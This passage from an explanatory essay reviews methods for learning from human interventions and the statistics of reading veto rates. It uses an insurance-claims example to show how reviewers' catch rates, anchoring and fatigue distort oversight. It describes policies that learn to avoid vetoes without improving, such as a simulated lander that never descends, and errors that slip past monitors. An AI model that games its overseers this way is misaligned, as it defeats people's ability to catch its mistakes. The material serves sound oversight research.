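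HG-DAgger trains a car to recover from trouble but makes no use of what the car did to get into it. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, addressed this with Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over when necessary. Sirius sorts the data into four classes: the original demonstrations, the robot's own actions, the person's takeovers, and the 15 robot actions before each takeover. Those 15 actions last about two seconds, roughly the operator's reaction time. In training, the takeovers get half of the total weight, although they are a small share of the recorded data, and the actions just before them get none.

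Sirius achieved success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods, on tasks such as fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. Performance fell when the researchers removed the special treatment of any one class. It was highest when takeovers made up half of the data, perhaps because a larger share left too little variety. In another test, the researchers kept only the 500 recorded runs with the most takeovers, out of more than 3,000. The policy did at least as well as with all the data and learned twice as fast, so most of what the robot needed was in the runs where somebody had stepped in. However, each task had only one operator, and another person might have taken over earlier, later or for different reasons.

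### Modelling the decision to intervene

Sirius copies some of the actions that the operator let pass, but has no account of why the operator let them pass. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, supplied one. They argue that someone watching a robot load a dishwasher is more likely to step in when its arm swings towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because the consequences are worse. The decision also depends on what the person expects the robot to do next, and on how much effort it takes to intervene. In simplified form, the probability that the person intervenes is

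*P* = Φ(*g* − *c*)

Here *g* is how much better the person's own action would be than the one they expect from the robot, and *c* is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 16% for −1.

Suppose the officer thinks refusing a bill is 2 units better than paying it on this scale. If a veto takes a single click and *c* is 1, the probability that she vetoes is 84%. If she has to fill in a form explaining why and *c* is 3, the probability falls to 16%. Her opinion of the bill is the same in both cases, but the absence of a veto is much weaker evidence of approval when she has to fill in the form.

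MILE trains the robot's policy together with a second network that estimates what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both until the formula predicts when the person did and didn't take over, and the policy also learns to copy the person's actions during takeovers. The policy therefore learns from every moment the person was watching.

MILE did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks, but the simulated supervisors followed the same formula MILE uses to interpret them, which gave it an advantage. Better evidence comes from a test in which a real person supervised a real robot arm as it pushed an eight-sided block through a matching hole with very little clearance. The initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not do this. After four rounds with three recorded attempts each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while rival imitation methods barely improved. In a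 separate study, ten participants controlled the robot about 30% to 40% of the time, and MILE predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicted no intervention.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current situation, whereas people often wait to see whether a robot will correct itself. The model also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. In the insurer's system the officer would see the actual decision, so she wouldn't need to guess. But the formula has no term for a person who isn't looking, so a day on which she never opened the queue would count as mild approval.

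### Learning when to ask

All these methods require someone to watch the system continuously, at least during training. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) instead had the system learn when to ask for help. Earlier attempts at this used a measure of unfamiliarity, much like the disagreement among networks in HG-DAgger, but unfamiliarity is not the same as danger. In one of the paper's driving examples, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert stepped in, but the situation was familiar enough that the measure did not trigger a request for help. In another, the measure triggered a request on a curve the car could already handle.

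The AIM method learns to score each action higher the more likely the expert is to object to it. The expert first supervises two full drives and takes over when necessary. Training then pushes the score towards −1 for the expert's actions and towards +1 for actions the car would have taken in the same situations, wherever the two differ by more than a set amount. A further step passes high scores back to the moments before them, so the car can ask for help before it is in trouble. The car calls the expert when the score of its intended action exceeds a threshold, set so that only 5% of the situations it has handled alone would score higher. It takes control back when its intended action is close to the expert's.

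Cai and colleagues limited each method to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention, then tested the resulting policies on simulated roads that weren't used in training.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Steps driven in training | Steps driven by the expert | Success rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 2,000 | 900 | 61% |
| Thrifty-DAgger, which uses unfamiliarity and risk | Car | 9,500 | 2,000 | 58% |
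| AIM | Car | 7,700 | 1,900 | 82% |
| The expert itself | – | – | – | 84% |

When the researchers removed the step that passes scores backwards, AIM's success rate fell to 57%. On a second task, finding a way through a grid of rooms, AIM's success rate was 63%, compared with 42% for Thrifty-DAgger and 20% for HG-DAgger.

The result depends on what counts as effort. The time the expert spends watching counts against HG-DAgger's budget, but AIM's driving doesn't count until it requests the expert's help. AIM's car therefore drove about 5,800 steps with nobody watching. That is fine in a simulator, but on a public road nobody would be supervising its early mistakes. The study included no human drivers. Its expert was a neural network that rejected the car's action whenever it differed enough from the network's own.

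*UniIntervene++* (2026), also in robotics, automates more of the supervisor's work. A learned agent chooses when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control, but the person can still take over if needed.

### Many policies can avoid a veto

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows why using bare vetoes to train a system to receive as few as possible can go badly wrong, even when the person never makes a mistake. A method called RLIF trains a policy this way, by penalizing it whenever a person intervenes and giving it no other reward.

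Suppose the insurer receives ten kinds of claim, and a policy either pays or refuses all claims of each kind. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible policies. The correct one pays seven kinds and refuses three. If the officer vetoes every wrong payment but never looks at refusals, any policy that refuses those three kinds will avoid her vetoes, whatever it does with the other seven. There are 2⁷, or 128, such policies, including the correct one and one that refuses every claim. If she also vetoed every wrong refusal, only the correct policy would avoid her vetoes.

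The paper's geometry generalises this to policies that choose with some randomness and whose actions affect what happens next. Each policy corresponds to a list *d*(*s*, *a*) of how often it ends up in each situation *s* and takes each action *a* there, with later steps counting for less. Plotted as points, the lists for all possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, called a polytope. If *φ*(*s*, *a*) is the chance that the person intervenes, the policy's expected rate of intervention is

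*I*(*d*) = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) *φ*(*s*, *a*)

Because this rate is a weighted sum, the policies with the lowest rate fill one face of the solid. The face is a single point if the person objects to every departure from a single best course of action, but it is very large and includes many useless policies if the person objects only to one bad action in one situation. The paper measures how informative the interventions are by the gap in real performance between the best and worst policies on the face.

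In a lunar lander simulation, for example, the supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground altogether.

Pronovost and colleagues propose a remedy called RIFT, which penalises interventions and adds a small penalty for departing from an earlier policy, such as a clone of an expert. Among the policies that avoid interventions, it therefore favours those close to the clone. Suppose that, of the ten kinds of claim, the clone wrongly pays the three that the officer vetoes and wrongly refuses one of the seven valid kinds. RIFT would correct the three payments but leave the wrong refusal in place, because the officer never vetoes it. Nothing in RLIF would favour keeping the clone's correct decisions on the other six kinds.

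RIFT also performs better when the supervisor is unreliable. The table shows the lander's success rates when the supervisor reacted late, missed cases, or stopped good flights.

| Supervisor's behaviour | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 90% of the moments that call for intervention | 45% | 99% |
| Has a 90% chance of wrongly stopping a good flight | 67% | 91% |
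| Has a 99% chance of wrongly stopping a good flight | 59% | 61% |

These figures come from simulated supervisors whose misses were random. A supervisor who misses 90% of bad moments at random will still eventually object to every kind of mistake. But an officer who never recognises forged receipts will never object to that mistake, so a policy that pays them can still avoid her vetoes.

RIFT's success also depends on what the earlier policy has learned. In one test, the researchers built that policy from the intervention signal alone. The policy landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its performance. The insurer should keep the clone it built from the officer's own decisions and use her vetoes to correct it, because the system may not learn what a good decision looks like from vetoes alone.

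### How people actually intervene

Much of this work relies on simulated people. The simulated supervisors in the AIM and RIFT studies mostly object as soon as an action is sufficiently different from, or worse than, what an expert would do. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked that assumption against eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. All eight were familiar with controlling robots remotely. The study recorded 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers also trained a highly successful policy for each task and used it to estimate how far the robot was from its goal at any moment and how good each action was.

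The robot's actions were about as good when people took over as at other times. People tended to step in after the robot had made little progress for a while or had gone backwards. This held for every participant and every task.

A model based on recent progress therefore predicted takeovers better than one based on the quality of the current action. It caught 61% of the takeovers in data the researchers had set aside, while the action-quality model caught 45%. But only 17.5% of the progress model's takeover predictions were correct, compared with 11.4% for the action-quality model and 8.4% for random guesses made at the human rate. Most of what makes a person step in at one moment and not another remains unexplained.

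The corrections were also worse than HG-DAgger and its successors assume. After an action taken during a takeover, the robot was on average 3.16 times as far from the goal, in steps, as it would have been after the best action. For ordinary human demonstrations the ratio was 1.91. In 30% of takeovers the person moved the robot further from its goal. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections. The corrections may have been poor partly because people who take over start from a position they didn't choose. Sometimes they also had a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

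Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as suggestions. Their method uses reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task, and adds a bonus to the person's actions during a takeover so that the robot tries them more often. It keeps two estimates of each action's value. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other counts only success at the task, and both estimates use it to value future steps. Without this separation, the bonus would also raise the estimated value of the mistakes that caused the takeover, and the robot would learn that getting stuck leads to a reward. As takeovers become rare, the bonus matters less and the robot's choices depend more on success at the task.

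On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers then used it to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two arms. The robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections never completed the task. Q-OIL also needed only 17 takeovers in training, compared with 36 for the other method. Much of Q-OIL's advantage comes from relying less on imperfect corrections, since copying was competitive when a simulated supervisor gave perfect ones.

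The choice of simulated person can even change which method appears best. Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with those from three kinds of simulated supervisor. The supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the people, while the one that reacted to bad individual actions produced a different ranking, more favorable to HG-DAgger. This is a reason for caution about AIM's lead in particular, although the human evidence comes from a few people moving objects with a robot arm.

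Progress has little chance to stall in separate suitcase claims, because each ends with one decision. The ankle claim is more like the robot's tasks. The officer may let several doubtful bills through and step in only when the total starts to look high. If so, the timing of her veto is weak evidence about the ninth bill itself.

### What the officer's veto would change

Suppose the officer stops the ninth payment, then takes over and asks for the traveller's medical records. Each method would use her intervention differently.

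| Method | Effect on bills like the ninth | Treatment of the first eight payments |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | Blocks similar payments and penalises the policy for proposing them | Uses them as examples of payments to allow |
| HG-DAgger | Copies her request for records | Ignores them |
| Sirius | Copies her request and gives it extra weight | Discards the last few and copies the rest |
| MILE | Makes her request more likely | Takes them as weak evidence that paying was acceptable |
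| AIM | Copies her request and learns to consult her before paying | May learn to consult her earlier in similar claims |
| RLIF | Penalises the payment | Passes some of the penalty back to them |
| RIFT | Penalises the payment but stays close to the clone | Passes some of the penalty back, but stays close to the clone |
| Q-OIL | Adds a bonus to her request | Judges them by how the whole claim turns out |

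If she had pressed the veto button and done nothing else, HG-DAgger would have nothing to copy and Q-OIL would have nothing to reward. RLIF, RIFT and the blocker could still learn from the veto.

The blocker, Sirius and MILE would tend to reinforce the system's original mistake, because the officer let the first payment through. HG-DAgger would leave it uncorrected. AIM, RLIF and RIFT can trace a problem back to earlier decisions, but they can't tell from one veto which of the eight payments was the mistake. They would need many similar claims, including some in which the system asked for records at the start and the officer had no objection later. Q-OIL could learn to ask for records sooner if the insurer can score the finished claim, for instance by having an auditor review it.

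The officer could also explain her veto. Saunders and colleagues suggested collecting explanations of what made a blocked action catastrophic, though this would mean more work for the person. A driver who has just grabbed the wheel can't write an explanation, but the claims officer has until the payments go out at five. She could type "old fracture, see first hospital letter" in a few seconds, and the engineer could then go straight to the first bill.

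## What the veto rate measures

Suppose the insurer's system has run in veto mode for a year, and the officer now stops only 20 of its 1,000 decisions a week. Her manager points out that the company is paying her to agree with a machine 98% of the time, and proposes to let it decide alone. That argument depends on four premises:

1. The officer vetoes bad decisions and only bad decisions. If she misses some, the system makes more mistakes than her vetoes reveal. If she also stops good decisions, it may make fewer.
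2. Future claims will resemble past ones. If they don't, a good record on summer's lost suitcases is a poor guide to winter's broken legs.
3. The system will act the same when nobody can veto it. If it won't, the record describes behaviour that ends at the handover.
4. The sample was large enough to reveal rare, severe errors. If it wasn't, a clean record may only mean that none has turned up yet.

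Some promotion rules rely on this argument. Weber and Taneja track the share of a system's outputs that a person corrects. A system moves up a tier only if this share is below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three review periods earlier, a person approves the move, and the system scores well enough on a validated automatic scorer, where one exists. Weber and Taneja concede that a low share can mean either that the system is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting occasional test errors to find out which.

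### Three ways to get 20 vetoes

Vetoes come from two sources. A share *e* of the system's decisions is bad, and the officer vetoes a share *s* of those, which is her catch rate. The other decisions are acceptable, and she vetoes a share *f* of them, which is her false-veto rate. The veto rate *v* is therefore

*v* = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

One equation with three unknowns has many solutions. All three rows of this table produce 20 vetoes in a week of 1,000 claims.

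| Situation | *e* | *s* | *f* | Bad decisions vetoed | Good decisions vetoed | Bad decisions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, alert officer | 2% | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive officer | 10% | 15% | 0.56% | 15 | 5 | 85 |
| Perfect system, fussy officer | 0% | – | 2% | 0 | 20 | 0 |

If the handover removed the alert officer, 20 bad decisions a week would go through instead of none. If it removed the inattentive officer, the number would rise from 85 to 100, though five good decisions that she now blocks would also go through. Removing the fussy officer would only improve the results. If the claims and the system stay the same, the handover can add at most as many bad decisions as the officer now vetoes. A low veto rate therefore means that she can't be preventing many mistakes, but the system may still be making many.

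A falling veto rate is just as ambiguous. If the error rate stays at 10% and the false-veto rate at 0.56%, but the officer's catch rate drops from 40% to 15% as she loses interest, the veto rate falls from 4.5% to 2%. Under Weber and Taneja's rule, this drop would count as improvement by the system.

### Working back to the error rate

The insurer can solve the equation for *e* if it measures the other quantities:

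*e* = (*v* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

It can estimate *s* by mixing seeded errors, which are proposals known to be bad, with the real ones and measuring the share she vetoes. It can estimate *f* the same way, using decisions that an auditor has confirmed are right. Suppose her veto rate on real claims is 3%, her false-veto rate is 1%, and she catches 40% of the seeded errors. The system's error rate is then 0.02 / 0.39, or about 5.1%. She misses 60% of those errors, so about 3.1% of all decisions are bad and go through, slightly more than the 3% she vetoes.

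Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rapid HIV test results from 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa, of whom twelve (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%, because about seven of the twelve positives would be false.

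The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About four-fifths of the variance arises because the validation study had only 32 uninfected people. When real cases are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can outweigh them. The insurer's 5.1% is also sensitive to the officer's false-veto rate. The estimate of the system's error rate would be 7.5% if the false-veto rate were 0% instead of 1%, 2.6% if it were 2%, and zero if it were 3%.

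The catch rate is uncertain too. If the 40% came from 50 seeded errors, of which she caught 20, her true catch rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 28% and 54%. That alone would put the system's error rate between 3.8% and 7.5%. Combining all the sources of sampling error gives a variance of

[*v*(1 − *v*)/*n* + *e*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m* + (1 − *e*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*r*] / (*s* − *f*)²

where *n* is the number of real decisions, *m* the number of seeded errors and *r* the number of decisions known to be good. With 1,000 real decisions, 50 seeded errors and 200 good decisions, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the error rate could be anything from 0.5% to 9.8%. About half of the variance comes from the false-veto rate, and only 15% from the catch rate. The insurer would learn more by adding good decisions to the test than by planting more bad ones. If it multiplied all three numbers by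 ten, the range would narrow to between 3.7% and 6.6%.

Computer scientists now use the same correction when one AI model grades another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes a method for allocating the test cases to make the final range as narrow as possible.

No allocation helps much if the reviewer barely distinguishes good decisions from bad ones, because the variance is divided by (*s* − *f*)². If the officer's catch rate were 13.6% instead of 40%, the gap between *s* and *f* would shrink from 39 points to 12.6, and the same uncertainty in her veto rate would cause three times as much error in the estimate. If she vetoed good and bad decisions equally often, her veto rate would be the same however many bad decisions the system made. The formula can also give a negative answer, for example when she vetoes 1% of real decisions but 2% of those known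 to be good. A negative answer means that either chance has distorted one of the figures or the tests don't resemble her real work.

That resemblance is the hardest condition to meet. An engineer who needs 50 seeded errors quickly will probably change some dates and swap some names. The system's own mistakes, such as paying on a competent forgery, may be harder to spot. If so, the measured catch rate will be too high and the estimated error rate too low.

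Even a catch rate measured on real mistakes may not apply to a different system. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model grade two other models' answers to the same biology questions. The share of right answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted, equivalent to *s* − *f*, was 0.53 for one model and only 0.18 for the other. On mathematics questions, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.64. In one of the two subjects, using a single correction for both models made the more accurate one look worse, with high apparent confidence. In some of Fiedler's simulations, a correction taken from another model was worse than none.

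An insurer that trains its system on an officer's vetoes should expect her catch rate to fall, because training removes the errors she catches and leaves the ones she misses. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong. Sixty are duplicate receipts and similar errors, which she always catches, and 40 are forgeries, which she never catches, so her catch rate is 60%. Retraining on her vetoes eliminates the 60 and leaves the 40, which lowers her catch rate to zero. If she never vetoes a good decision, her veto rate is now zero too, and an engineer who still assumes a 60% catch rate will calculate an error rate of zero when the true rate is 4%. The insurer therefore has to measure the catch rate again after each round of training, using seeded errors that resemble the mistakes the new version makes.

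### No vetoes in 300 claims

If the officer vetoes nothing, the statistical rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the error rate. If each decision has a probability *p* of being an error that she vetoes, the probability of no vetoes in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 decisions without a veto, it is therefore reasonable to conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%.

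But *p* is the rate of errors she catches, which is *e* × *s*. The ceiling on the error rate itself is

*e* < 3 / (*n* × *s*)

If she catches every error, the ceiling after 300 decisions is 1%. Paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the AI company's programming assistant. If she catches errors at that rate, the ceiling is about 7.4%.

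Medical researchers have long had to interpret trials in which nobody reported a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In the formula, *s* is thoroughness and *n* is the number of patients, and halving either one doubles the ceiling.

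The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug safety. If 60 of the 300 claims were medical bills, the ceiling on their error rate is 5% with a perfect reviewer and 37% with one who catches 13.6% of errors. The actual rate may be much lower, but 60 bills are too few to show it.

It takes far more cases to show that an error is very rare. To show with the same confidence that the system makes a certain severe mistake less than once in 10,000 claims, the officer would have to see 30,000 claims without one. That would take 30 weeks if she caught every such mistake, and more than four years if she caught only 13.6% of them. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem, with miles instead of claims. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If 200 of the 300 claims came from passengers on the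 same cancelled flight, those 200 would be closer to one test than to 200.

A short trial gives only a rough estimate of the disagreement rate. Under Utah's plan, Legion, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions, can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, a rate of 1.6%. At the same 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%. Even with no disagreements, the upper limit would be 1.2%. These limits apply to the system's error rate only if the doctors notice every error.

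### How bad the errors are

A veto rate gives a mistake over a €50 suitcase strap the same weight as a mistake over a hospital stay. Suppose that in a typical week the system makes 20 small errors that would each cost €50, and the officer catches 18 of them. It also approves one forged hospital bill for €10,000, and she catches one in five of these. On average, she vetoes 18.2 decisions a week, and the errors she misses cost €8,100.

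The engineers then fix all the small errors. Vetoes fall from 18.2 a week to one every five weeks, a drop of 99%. The cost of the errors she misses falls from €8,100 to €8,000. In general, the expected harm per decision that gets past a reviewer is

Σ *e*ₖ × (1 − *s*ₖ) × *h*ₖ

where *h*ₖ is the harm from one error of type *k*, and *e*ₖ and *s*ₖ are how often the system makes it and how often the reviewer catches it. The veto rate contains no *h* at all.

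One response is to treat severe errors separately. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI systems, allows a system more autonomy only if its error rate is below a threshold and the review period contained no critical errors. A single critical error immediately reduces the system's autonomy. This improves on a simple count, but it works only if someone notices the critical error. If the system pays one forged hospital bill a week and each has a one-in-five chance of being caught, it has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing a four-week review with all four forgeries undetected.

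The insurer would also have to decide in advance what counts as severe. Anthropic did this when it examined coding sessions that its safety checks had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, since an unrequested deletion is a different problem from a requested one. An insurer could grade its vetoes and audit findings similarly, with separate counts for delays, wrong amounts and refusals that leave a traveller unable to pay for treatment.

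### When the claims change

Even a perfect reviewer's veto rate can mislead if the mix of claims later changes. Suppose the system gets 1% of baggage and delay claims wrong and 20% of medical claims. In a week in October, the insurer receives 900 baggage and delay claims and 100 medical claims, so the system makes 9 + 20 = 29 errors. The officer vetoes exactly those 29 decisions, for a veto rate of 2.9%, and her manager removes the veto in November. By February, more customers are on ski trips, and 400 of the 1,000 weekly claims are medical. The system now makes 6 + 80 = 86 errors a week, although its error rate on each kind of claim hasn't changed.

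The manager could have predicted the 8.6% by keeping separate figures for each kind of claim and weighting them by February's expected mix. If the officer catches more errors in some kinds of claim than in others, the manager also needs a separate catch rate and false-veto rate for each kind, as Edwards and colleagues explain for medical tests that work better in some groups than in others. Weighting can't help with claims that have no precedent. If a volcano grounds every flight in Europe for a week, the insurer may receive thousands of claims of a kind that neither the officer nor the system has seen.

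The average may also hide where performance has dropped. In Weber and Taneja's small trial, the system's mean score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic within the same profession. Its command of the professional's method held up, but it scored 0.770 for giving a clear and realistic next step and 0.870 for staying within safe limits. A language model assigned these scores, so they are more useful for identifying a pattern to look for than for measuring the size of the problem.

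A change in the mix of decisions can change the veto rate even if nothing else changes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of the assistant's requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans may contain more to object to, or people may read them more carefully, and the percentages alone don't show which. If plans went from 10% of all proposals to 2%, the combined rejection rate would fall from 6.6% to 3.7% with no change in the assistant or its users.

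The handover can change which cases the system receives. When the officer stops the ninth bill for the skier's ankle and asks for medical records, they show the old fracture and the claim ends. Without her, the system pays the ninth bill and then receives a tenth, with nine approved payments already on file. It may never have handled such a file, because in veto mode she always stepped in first. The cloned driver had the same problem. A system can also behave differently without a reviewer because of what it learned from her vetoes, and the record from veto mode can't show that either.

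### The reviewer's standard

Two careful officers could watch the same system handle the same claims, and one might veto 1% of its decisions while the other vetoes 6%. The first stops a payment only if it is clearly wrong, while the second stops any payment she would have handled differently.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, compared these two standards in a driving simulator. The supervisor, called the teacher, was a program that had already learned to drive, sometimes not very well. It watched a second program, the student, and took the wheel when a set condition was met. In an earlier method called EGPO, the teacher intervenes whenever the student's action differs enough from its own. In the researchers' method, TS2C, it intervenes when

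*V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *ε*

Here *V*(*s*) is the teacher's estimate of the total reward if it drives from situation *s* onwards. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its estimate if the student takes action *a* first and the teacher drives from then on, and *ε* is the largest loss allowed before the teacher steps in. The teacher also steps in when its estimates are too uncertain, which suggests an unfamiliar situation.

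In one of the paper's examples, the student tries to overtake a slow car, but the cautious teacher would stay behind it. The EGPO teacher takes over and follows the slow car, so the student never gets past. The TS2C teacher lets the student overtake because it predicts that this will turn out at least as well as staying behind.

EGPO's intervention rate stayed high throughout training, while TS2C's dropped quickly once the student took control. The high rate didn't mean that EGPO's teacher was preventing more harm. With mediocre or poor teachers, EGPO's students performed much worse than TS2C's, and they crashed and left the road more often during training, because the teacher kept forcing them to drive as it did. TS2C also performed poorly when the researchers gave it the stricter rule.

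The difference in intervention rates only partly reflects standards. Xue and colleagues chose TS2C's thresholds to keep the average rate below 5%, and they penalised the student for actions that led to an intervention. A claims manager could similarly get a low veto rate by telling the officer to veto only serious mistakes.

Under the tolerant standard, small losses can also accumulate, because each action the teacher lets pass may be slightly worse than the teacher's own. Xue and colleagues prove a limit on the total shortfall. When interventions are very rare, this limit approaches *ε*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* sets how much later rewards count. With their setting of *γ* = 0.99, that is 100 times the loss tolerated at a single step. An officer who lets forty medical bills through because each is only a little too high could end up with an expensive claim without having vetoed any of them.

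The definition of *Q* also assumes that the teacher drives after the student's action, so an action can pass this test because the teacher would be there to deal with the consequences. The officer may likewise allow a doubtful first payment because she expects to see the second. Her silence then means that the payment is acceptable while she is still reviewing the claim, which is of little use to a manager who wants to know what happens without her review.

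### Fewer vetoes than disagreements

The insurer can also compare the veto rate with how often the officer disagreed with the system in shadow mode. Suppose she disagreed on 5% of claims in shadow mode and vetoes 2% in veto mode. If the system and the claims haven't changed, she lets stand about 30 decisions each week that she would have made differently.

Some of this gap may be harmless, because she tolerates some decisions she would not have made herself. For example, a suitcase arrives 23 hours late and the contract covers delays of "about a day". She would refuse the claim and the system would pay it, but she thinks either answer is defensible. This counts as a disagreement in shadow mode, but in veto mode she sees no reason to intervene.

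Effort can widen the gap, as Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula for interventions predicts. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking an AI's suggestions corrected them less often when they had to fix any error they reported.

More troublingly, seeing the system's decision may change the officer's own. In *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) compared how often people chose a given label for an image with and without a computer proposing it. Many of the images were ambiguous. In all four image collections, people chose the label more often when the computer had proposed it.

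| Image collection | Chose the label unprompted | Chose it when proposed | Fall in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 73.8% | 78.6% | 19% |
| Turkey | 73.3% | 78.0% | 18% |
| MiceBone | 73.2% | 85.0% | 44% |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 41% |

Schmarje and colleagues model this as a linear relationship. If people would choose a label unprompted with probability *P*, they accept it as a proposal with a probability of about *δ* + (1 − *δ*)*P*, where *δ* is the extra pull of the proposal. The probability of rejecting it is then (1 − *δ*)(1 − *P*), so the veto rate is the shadow-mode disagreement rate multiplied by 1 − *δ*. Their estimates of *δ* from human choices ranged from 0.10 to 0.58, which would turn a shadow-mode disagreement rate of 5% into a veto rate of between 2.1% and 4.5%, even though the system had not improved. Those estimates come from labelling pictures, such as those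 of plankton, rather than deciding claims, so the officer's *δ* could lie outside that range.

It is sensible to be swayed by a good proposal. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

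A standard measure of this influence is the weight of advice:

*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 30%, sees the AI's 50% and settles on 40% has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. Wrong advice did not overturn right answers more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

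Tolerance and anchoring can combine to remove a veto. Suppose the officer would allow €400 of a €600 physiotherapy bill if she assessed it before seeing the system's decision, and she vetoes any payment more than €150 from her own figure. The system pays the full €600, which is €200 too high, so she should veto it. But if she sees the €600 first and gives it a weight of 0.5, her own figure becomes €500. The payment is then only €100 from her figure, and she lets it through.

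To find out how much of the gap is harmless, the insurer could have her decide a random sample of claims before she sees the system's decisions and chooses whether to veto them. An auditor would then examine the claims where she didn't veto the system's decision even though it differed from her blind one. If the auditor finds the system's decisions acceptable, she was being tolerant. If the auditor sides with her blind decisions, she was right at first and gave up the correct answer after seeing the system's.

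## Reviewers who let mistakes through

The claims officer can also let a bad decision through without forming her own view of it. Her attention may have drifted by the fortieth file of the morning. She may have seen so few mistakes lately that she no longer expects any, or she may assume the system is right today because it was right yesterday. Each of these lapses lowers the share of bad decisions she catches without making the system any better or worse.

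### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he examined the operators' working conditions and recreated them in a laboratory. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, for up to two hours. They had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

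Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so reminding reviewers to concentrate after they miss a forgery is unlikely to help much.

Since the 1960s, psychologists have used signal detection theory to work out what changes as people tire. For claims, the theory assumes that every decision makes the officer suspicious to some degree, and that she vetoes it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Bad decisions make her more suspicious on average, but some good decisions seem more suspicious than some bad ones. Her catch rate can fall because she raises the threshold, stops looking at some claims, or gets worse at telling good decisions from bad.

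These changes affect the veto rate very differently. Suppose 4% of the system's decisions are bad, and her suspicion follows a bell curve for both good and bad decisions but averages 1.5 standard deviations higher for the bad ones.

| The officer's state | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 44% | 5% | 6.6% |
| Needs more suspicion before she vetoes | 20% | 1% | 1.8% |
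| Looks at fewer than half of the claims | 20% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Looks at every claim but judges less well | 20% | 5% | 5.6% |

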